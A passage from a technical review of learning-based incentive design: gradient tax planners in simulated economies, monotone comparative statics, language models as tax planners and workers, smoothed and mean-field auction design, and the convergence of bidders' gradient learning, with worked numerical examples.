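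The largest test was a simulated economy in which agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. The planner sets tax rates for seven brackets in each of ten tax periods per episode and divides the revenue equally among the agents. Its objective is total income times an index of equality. Over four runs per method, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both the standard planner and US federal tax rates. Compared with the federal rates, it had lower equality but higher production, and the less skilled agents had higher incomes both before and after redistribution because there was more trade.

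The result was less stable when agents first trained without taxes. MetaGrad still beat the standard planner, but in one of the four runs welfare dropped suddenly after about 150,000 episodes. The federal rates are a fairly weak benchmark, since nobody designed them for this economy. The standard planner was a reimplementation of the AI Economist, an earlier system whose developers reported that it outperformed the federal rates. The reimplementation didn't, so it may have been poorly tuned.

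### How far ahead does MetaGrad look?

In every experiment, the planner differentiated through just one update per agent. One run of the economy shows the danger of this. After 1,300 episodes, MetaGrad had raised welfare by taxing skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were nearly equal. Production hadn't yet reacted, but it then collapsed, and activity was lowest at around episode 8,900. The planner later changed its tax rates and production recovered.

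A short horizon can also leave the planner at the wrong incentive permanently. In the fishing ground, a planner maximizing revenue and looking one round of best responses ahead settled on a toll of 4.8 instead of 6. If the agents instead change their use by r times the slope of their payoff, the planner computes a slope of Q − 2rt. For r = 0.1, this is zero in equilibrium at a toll of 9.2, which raises only 17, compared with 24 at the best toll. The planner's choice therefore depends on how fast the agents learn, which doesn't affect the best toll. The bias arises here because revenue includes the toll itself. For welfare, the one-update slope is −2r(12 − 2Q), which is zero at the right level of use for any r.

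MetaGrad also needs access to the agents' policy parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest that the planner could instead train models to imitate the agents' observed behaviour, as earlier methods have done. Errors in those models would affect the planner's gradient. A city can't read its drivers' policy parameters, so for human agents MetaGrad is a tool for simulations.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the agents reach an equilibrium. The paper aims to study how behaviour changes over time, and it argues that finding the exact best response to every intermediate incentive may be unnecessary. That is reasonable if the planner only wants a good final incentive, but someone still has to check how the agents respond to it in the long run. Wei and colleagues prove a convergence result for their own first-order method, but the proof has the gaps described earlier. Their method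 can also use standard reinforcement learning to estimate gradients.

### Predicting the direction from the order of payoffs

Sometimes the planner can predict the direction of a response without an experiment, using a method economists call monotone comparative statics. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed it for games in 1990, and Milgrom and Chris Shannon weakened its conditions in 1994. The method requires an order on the actions, such as from less to more effort, but no derivatives.

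The basic condition is increasing differences. A payoff u(x, y) has increasing differences if, for any x′ above x and y′ above y,

u(x′, y) − u(x, y) ≤ u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′).

Under this condition, moving up from x to x′ becomes more attractive as y rises. If y is the incentive, raising it never makes a lower action newly attractive. The bonus satisfies the condition despite its jump. Raising effort from below 1 to 1 or more adds B to the agent's payoff, so the gain increases with B. The gain from any other increase in effort doesn't depend on B, so a higher bonus never reduces effort.

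Single crossing, the weaker condition of Milgrom and Shannon, depends only on the sign of the gain from moving from x to x′. If x′ is at least as good as x at y, it must be at least as good at y′, and if it is strictly better at y, it must be strictly better at y′. *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* (2015) notes that increasing differences imply single crossing but not the reverse. If the gain from moving up falls from 2 to 1 as y rises, increasing differences fail, but single crossing can still hold because the gain stays positive.

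A game is supermodular if each agent's payoff has increasing differences between its own action and the others' actions, and a similar condition holds when an action has several parts. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) explains that such games have equilibria in which no agent randomises, even when actions are discrete. If the payoffs also have increasing differences between actions and the incentive, raising the incentive never lowers the highest or the lowest equilibrium.

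This is because, if the agents start at the highest equilibrium and the planner raises the incentive, each agent's highest best response stays the same or rises. Any rise makes higher actions more attractive to the others, so they may move up too. With finitely many actions, this process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium at least as high as the old one.

In the game of standards, let A be the higher action. Agent 1 gains 3p2 + s − 2 by choosing A instead of B, and this gain increases with both p2 and s. The lowest equilibrium is where both agents choose B and the highest is where both choose A, so a larger subsidy can never move either equilibrium toward B. The theorem doesn't cover the mixed equilibrium, which lies between these two and moves toward B as the subsidy grows. A planner that relied on the theorem would avoid the wrong sign that implicit differentiation gives at the mixed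 equilibrium.

The fishing ground isn't supermodular, because one agent's use makes extra use less attractive to the other. With two agents, reversing the order of agent 2's actions makes it supermodular. The theorem then implies that a toll on agent 2 alone lowers agent 2's use and raises agent 1's, but it doesn't give the size of either change. It doesn't determine the effect of a common toll, because in the reversed order that toll pushes agent 1's action down and agent 2's up. With three agents, no choice of reversals makes all the cross effects positive.

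Discontinuous demand, such as when every customer buys from the cheapest shop, can violate the single-crossing condition. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019) shows that in a class of such price-competition games, only half of the condition fails. The other half is enough to prove that equilibria exist and to compare them as costs change.

Knowing the direction can make search much faster. If effort never falls as the bonus rises, the planner can find the threshold by bisection. Starting with a range of 0 to 1, it tries a bonus of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on whether the agent works, and keeps halving the range. Ten trials reduce the range's width to less than 0.001, whatever the size of the jump. Bisection is much less useful when the planner sets many incentives at once, because the direction alone doesn't tell it how to trade one incentive against another.

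### Language models as planners and agents

Language models can propose whole rules instead of small changes to a list of numbers. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model sets tax rates for simulated workers, who are also language models. The workers have different personas, such as an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution or a public servant content with moderate rates. The planner model reads a summary of past results and proposes a schedule based on the US federal brackets. It revises the schedule only after a "tax year", so the workers have time to adapt to one schedule before they face the next.

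*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to design taxes, and reports greater equality without a large loss of productivity. Neither system needs the tax rules to be differentiable, so a planner could use the same approach for thresholds, exemptions and other discrete rules. But a language model's next proposal isn't a gradient estimate, and the convergence theorems for zeroth-order methods don't apply to it.

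The results also depend on whether the simulated workers respond to taxes as people do. Tax notches would be a good test. Many taxpayers in Pakistan didn't react to a notch, at least in the short run, so simulated workers that all avoided one perfectly would represent them poorly.

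## Can the rules be smoothed so that gradients work again?

Sampling methods leave an auction's rules unchanged, but their estimates of the slope are noisy. Another approach replaces the rule that causes the jump with a smooth one, differentiates the smoothed game exactly, and then bounds the difference between that game and the original.

### Dividing an indivisible item

In an ordinary auction the highest bidder gets the whole item. Kohring and colleagues instead give bidder i the share

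exp(b_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(b_j/λ),

where b_i is its bid and λ is a small positive temperature. (In this section λ always means this temperature, not the planner's incentive.) The formula is the logit response from the contract example, applied to the choice of winner. As λ shrinks, the highest bidder's share approaches 1. The bidders also share the bill. If p is the price that the winner would pay in the original auction, bidder i's payoff is its share times v_i − p, where v_i is the item's value to it.

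In the earlier first-price auction, a bidder values the item at 0.8, bids 0.3 and faces a rival equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 0.5. If the rival bids 0.32, the bidder loses under the original rules, and the slope of its payoff is 0. With smoothing at λ = 0.01, the bidder gets 12% of the item, and the slope is about +5 because a slightly higher bid would increase its share quickly. If the rival bids 0.2, the bidder gets almost the whole item, and the slope is close to −1, as it is under the original rules. Averaged over all the rival's bids, the smoothed slope is 0.40, which is the true slope of the expected payoff. Under the original rules, the slopes for individual rival bids average −0.6.

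Kohring and colleagues prove that sampled slopes are unbiased for the smoothed auction when prices, bidding strategies and the densities of bidders' values are all Lipschitz. The smoothed payoff has no jump, so the slope of its average equals the average of its slopes. However, the smoothed auction has slightly different best bids, and its slopes get noisier as λ shrinks. The table shows both effects with the rival's behaviour held fixed.

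| Temperature λ | Average slope at a bid of 0.3 | Standard deviation of one sampled slope | Best bid at a value of 0.8 | Best bid at a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 0.400 | 0.477 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 9.1 | 0.400 | 0.496 |
| Original auction | 0.40 (true slope) | | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The bias is largest for bids near 0.5. In the smoothed auction, part of the gain from bidding more comes from cases where the rival bids slightly higher, and this rival never bids above 0.5.

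### The error bound

An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain more than ε on average by changing only its own strategy. Kohring and colleagues prove that an ε-equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an (ε + O(λ))-equilibrium of the original auction.

The proof uses a bound Kλ on the difference between a bidder's average payoffs in the smoothed and original auctions. A deviation gains at most ε in the smoothed auction. The payoffs with and without the deviation each change by at most Kλ in the original auction, so the deviation gains at most ε + 2Kλ there.

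The bound on payoffs requires that densities and payments be bounded, and that bids rise strictly with values without becoming too flat. When bids are too flat, many rivals bid almost the same amount, so close contests, which smoothing distorts, are common. Under a weaker condition on flatness, the bound is proportional to √λ.

For two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and who each bid half their value, K is (1 + ln 2)/0.5, or about 3.4. With λ = 0.01, the theorem allows a bidder to gain up to 0.068 by deviating, even if ε is zero. This bound is very loose. Average payoffs in the two auctions differ by only about 0.0003, compared with the bound of 0.034, because a bidder's gains in narrow defeats nearly offset its losses in narrow wins.

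### Results, and how much to smooth

Kohring and colleagues trained neural networks to bid in auctions whose equilibria are known. They used λ = 0.01 and 2,000 updates, each based on 262,144 simulated auctions. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the learned bids and the equilibrium bids in first-price auctions. The other two methods estimate slopes from the original auction without differentiating it.

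| Items for sale | Smoothed auction | Evolution strategies | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.187 |

Each update also took about 17 times as long with evolution strategies, so comparing by number of updates favours them. Results for second-price auctions were similar. With eight items, the distances were 0.074 for smoothing, 0.214 for evolution strategies and 0.320 for REINFORCE.

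The auctions with several items were easier than they may sound because the auctioneer sold each item separately and owning one item didn't change the value of another. The equilibrium therefore repeats the one-item strategy for each item. All bidders also shared one network, which rules out asymmetric equilibria, and brief pretraining started them near truthful bids.

A smaller λ reduces bias but raises variance. In the example, estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 3,100 auctions at λ = 0.01 and 33,000 at λ = 0.001. Only rival bids within a few multiples of λ produce a large slope. Dividing λ by ten makes such bids ten times as rare and their slopes ten times as large, so the variance rises tenfold.

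Larger samples therefore allow a lower temperature λ. With 1,024 auctions per update, the best λ in the experiments was about 0.024 and the distance to equilibrium was 0.018. With 16,384 auctions, these fell to 0.012 and 0.0044. More data barely helped after that. With 4.2 million auctions, the best λ was 0.009 and the distance was 0.0042. Kohring and colleagues attribute the limit on λ to the variance of the gradient. But going from 16,384 to 4.2 million auctions should have cut that variance by a factor of 256, so the size of the networks or the number of updates may also have limited accuracy.

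### Large populations

An auction becomes smoother when it has thousands of bidders, even if its rules stay the same. Corecco and colleagues use this to design auctions that sell many identical goods over several rounds. In each round, the auctioneer observes the distribution of bids and decides what fraction α of the population receives a good. The goods go to the highest bidders, with ties at the lowest winning bid broken at random. The planner controls θ, the weights of a neural network that sets α and the payments.

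Bids come from a finite list and bidders may randomise, so a bidder's expected payoff is linear in its own bidding probabilities. A jump can still arise from the way other people's bids affect the chance of winning. In an infinite population, a bid of a wins with probability

(α − share of bidders above a) / (share of bidders at a),

or with probability 0 or 1 if this number falls outside that range. Suppose there are goods for 40% of the population, 30% bid more than 0.5 and 20% bid exactly 0.5. A bid of 0.5 then wins half the time. If one percentage point more of the population bids above 0.5, the chance falls to 45%, so it changes continuously.

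The formula fails when nobody bids a and the share bidding above a is exactly α. For example, if α is 40% and nobody bids 0.5, a lone bidder who tried 0.5 would lose if 40% bid more, but would certainly win if only 39.9% did. The theory excludes distributions where the formula fails. Entropy regularisation, which rewards bidders for randomising, prevents them by giving every possible bid a positive probability.

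For strategies that meet this condition, and rules that are Lipschitz, the O(1/√N) error bound for N bidders applies to both the possible gain from deviating and the planner's objective. Corecco and colleagues had to prove this separately for auctions because the usual proofs assume that the rules are Lipschitz throughout and that bidders win or lose independently.

The constant in front of 1/√N can be enormous because it is inversely proportional to the smallest bidding probability and, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a regularised equilibrium, bidders follow a logit response with temperature τ, the weight on entropy. The experiments used τ = 0.001, so a bid that earns 0.02 less than the best one is about 500 million times less likely. With probabilities this small, the proven bound is useless for any realistic number of bidders.

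Simulations were more encouraging. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already very close to that of the infinite population. Corecco and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train one bidder against 999 others who followed the mean-field equilibrium, and the trained bidder found no better strategy. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the training might have missed one.

### The adjoint algorithm

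To compute the hypergradient, Corecco and colleagues unroll the bidders' learning. Their algorithm is called AMID, for adjoint mean-field incentive design. Let z_t contain the logarithms of the bidding probabilities at step t, up to a rescaling, and let q be the expected payoff from each bid, including later rounds. With learning rate η, the bidders update by

z_(t+1) = (1 − ητ)·z_t + η·q(z_t, θ).

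AMID then applies unrolled differentiation in reverse mode to these updates, which gives the exact gradient of the objective after a fixed number of learning steps. This uses less memory than ordinary backpropagation, which stores every intermediate result in the calculation of q, a calculation that runs forwards and backwards through all the rounds of the auction. AMID stores only z_t and recomputes the rest. It can reduce memory use further by keeping, say, every 20th of 400 steps and recomputing the steps between them when needed.

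| Auction rounds | Memory, ordinary backpropagation | Memory, AMID |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,760 MiB | 560 MiB |
| 10 | 8,746 MiB | 586 MiB |
| 25 | 16,960 MiB | 826 MiB |
| 50 | did not run | 1,076 MiB |

At 25 rounds AMID uses 95% less memory, and it takes slightly less time (0.67 seconds against 0.71).

AMID's auctions earned more revenue than a simple first-price auction in all three main settings. They also earned more than auctions designed by three methods that used no derivatives, two of which relied on two-point differences. AMID still beat these alternatives when bidders avoided risk, sought risk or discounted later rounds.

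The comparison with two-point differences favored derivatives, because the noise in these estimates grows with the number of incentive parameters and the planner's network had about 200,000 weights. A planner who sets only a few numbers would lose much less by avoiding derivatives. The first-price benchmark also appears to have had no reserve price (a minimum bid). With two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reserve of 0.5 alone raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. When Corecco and colleagues restricted AMID to rules that couldn't react to the observed bids, its advantage over the first-price auction was much smaller.

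### A small payoff error can hide a large bidding error

The error bounds for both approaches limit how much a bidder could gain by deviating. They give little information about how far its bid is from the equilibrium bid, which matters because the planner's revenue depends on bids.

In the auction with one item, REINFORCE left bidders with a worst-case loss of 0.003, slightly less than the 0.004 for smoothing, although its bids were four times as far from equilibrium. This is possible because payoffs are almost flat near the best bid. For the bidder with a value of 0.8, bidding d away from the best bid lowers expected payoff by 2d², so bidding 0.38 instead of 0.40 lowers it by only 0.0008. The theorem allows a loss of up to 0.068, which would permit this bidder to bid as low as 0.22.

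The problem is worse for bidders who rarely win. Suppose eight bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids 0.4375 and earns 0.0005 on average. Any other bid from 0 to 0.5 reduces its average earnings by at most that amount. Such errors hardly affect revenue, since the highest value is below 0.5 in only one auction in 256. But a planner who wants to know how weak bidders would react to a subsidy could get a meaningless answer from an equilibrium that looks almost exact.

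### Close equilibria with different derivatives

A solver can compute bids or actions accurately and still get their sensitivities wrong. Suppose a solver for the fishing ground rounds each agent's use to the nearest 0.01. Its answer is never wrong by more than 0.005, and neither agent could gain more than 0.00006 by deviating. But the answer's derivative with respect to the toll is zero wherever it exists, while the true sensitivity is −1/3. This is because the rounded answer falls in steps of 0.01 as the toll rises, and the derivative exists only on the flat stretches between steps.

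The same thing can happen in a smoothed auction. Suppose the planner promises one bidder a subsidy for winning, which has the same effect as raising the bidder's value. With a value of 0.98 and the rival's behaviour fixed, the bidder's best bid in the original auction is 0.49, and it rises by 0.5 per unit of subsidy. In the smoothed auction with λ = 0.01, the best bid is 0.474, an error of about 3%, but it rises by only 0.19 per unit, an error of more than 60%. At λ = 0.001, both numbers are close to correct, but the slopes are noisier.

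Implicit differentiation also needs second derivatives of the payoffs, but Kohring and colleagues' theorem on unbiased gradients covers only first derivatives. In a smoothed first-price auction, the shared price is the highest bid, which has a kink where two bids are equal. The slope of a bidder's payoff therefore jumps by −1/2 as its bid passes the rival's, and an average of sampled second derivatives omits this jump.

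For the bidder with a value of 0.8, the sampled second derivatives average −3 at a bid of 0.4, but the true second derivative is −4. The slope of the bidder's payoff rises by 2 per unit of subsidy, so its bid should rise by 2/4 = 0.5, but the sampled average gives 2/3 ≈ 0.67. If each bidder paid its own bid for its share of the item, instead of the highest bid, the kink would disappear and the average would be correct. The estimates would still be noisy. At λ = 0.01, one sampled second derivative has a standard deviation of about 100. The variance grows like 1/λ³, so cutting λ to a tenth multiplies the variance by about 1,000.

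Corecco and colleagues give conditions under which AMID's unrolled derivatives converge to those of an equilibrium. The bidders' learning must converge for all nearby rules, q must be continuously differentiable near the equilibrium, and every eigenvalue of ∂q/∂z must be smaller than τ in absolute value. A large enough τ ensures the last condition, but it also makes the bidders randomise more than they would in the real auction. At τ = 0.001 the eigenvalue condition is strict. After 400 or 500 steps, bidders in the experiments have little to gain by deviating, which supports the convergence of their strategies. The experiments don't test whether the derivatives have also converged. They may not have, since in the bridge network a derivative kept growing after the traffic on the routes had settled.

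For auctions, Corecco and colleagues prove that each learning step has a derivative almost everywhere. This alone doesn't rule out jumps, since a step function also has a derivative almost everywhere. Their proof also shows that the learning step is Lipschitz when every bid has positive probability, which does rule out jumps. But the Lipschitz constant can grow in inverse proportion to the smallest bidding probability, so the learning step may still have steep, narrow ramps that sampled gradients almost always miss.

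A planner can check a computed sensitivity by solving for the equilibrium at two incentives and comparing the results. In the fishing ground, comparing the rounded equilibria at tolls of 2.5 and 3.5 gives the slope to within 0.01. The gap between the incentives has to be much larger than the error in the equilibria, but small enough that the true response is nearly linear across it.

### Do bidders who follow gradients reach equilibrium?

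Correct slopes are not enough if the bidders' learning fails to converge. The first-price auction isn't monotone, so the convergence theory for the projection method doesn't apply. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, prove convergence in another way. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both use the strategy a(v), which gives the bid for each value v. The slope of a bidder's expected payoff is

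−v + (v − a(v))/a′(v).

The −v term is the average realised slope, since a bidder with value v wins with probability v. The rest is the boundary term, which is the gain from winning more often.

In equilibrium a(v) = v/2. Let y(v) = a(v) − v/2 be the error in the current bid. At a value strictly between 0 and 1 where y is largest or smallest, y′(v) = 0, so a′(v) = 1/2 and the slope simplifies to −2y. The bid there therefore moves toward v/2, and the largest error shrinks. The standard proofs fail because the average squared error can increase. The full proof also covers the end points and strategies with kinks or flat stretches.

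Convergence can be very slow. For evenly spread values, the bound on the largest error after learning time t is e^(−t) for two bidders and

(1 + (n − 2)t)^(−1/(n−2))

for n bidders, if n is at least 3. This bound reaches 0.1 at t = 2.3 with two bidders, 9 with three, about 50 with four and 12.5 million with ten. From some starting strategies, the error really does shrink at this power of t. Bidders with low values almost never win when there are many rivals, so their payoffs give them almost no reason to adjust.

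Bichler and colleagues assume that all bidders share one strategy and update it together. Whether bidders who learn independently also converge is an open question. Their results also show that learning can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. In one pricing game, a parameter changes the sellers' payoffs without changing the slopes that drive their learning. A seller with cost c always ends up charging (1 + c)/2, but this is an equilibrium only if the parameter is at most 27/16. Above that, the seller with the lowest cost would gain by changing its price by a large amount. A planner who controlled this parameter would always compute a sensitivity of zero and would not notice when these prices stopped being an equilibrium.

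*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) studies repeated auctions in which bidders' values are fixed and both values and bids are whole numbers. The two bidders with the highest values, v1 and v2, adjust their bidding probabilities by projected gradient steps, and the others can do anything except bid above their values. With suitable step sizes, the long-run average revenue is at least v2 − 2, and the winner's value averages at least v1 − 2. If v1 exceeds v2 by more than 2, average revenue converges to v2 and the winner's average value converges to v1. With values of 100 and 80, for example, the average price approaches 80. Earlier results for this kind of learning required at least three bidders tied for the highest value.

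The theorem concerns averages over time, so the bids may keep changing. If they do, there is no settled equilibrium to differentiate, but a planner can still compare long-run average revenue under two sets of rules.
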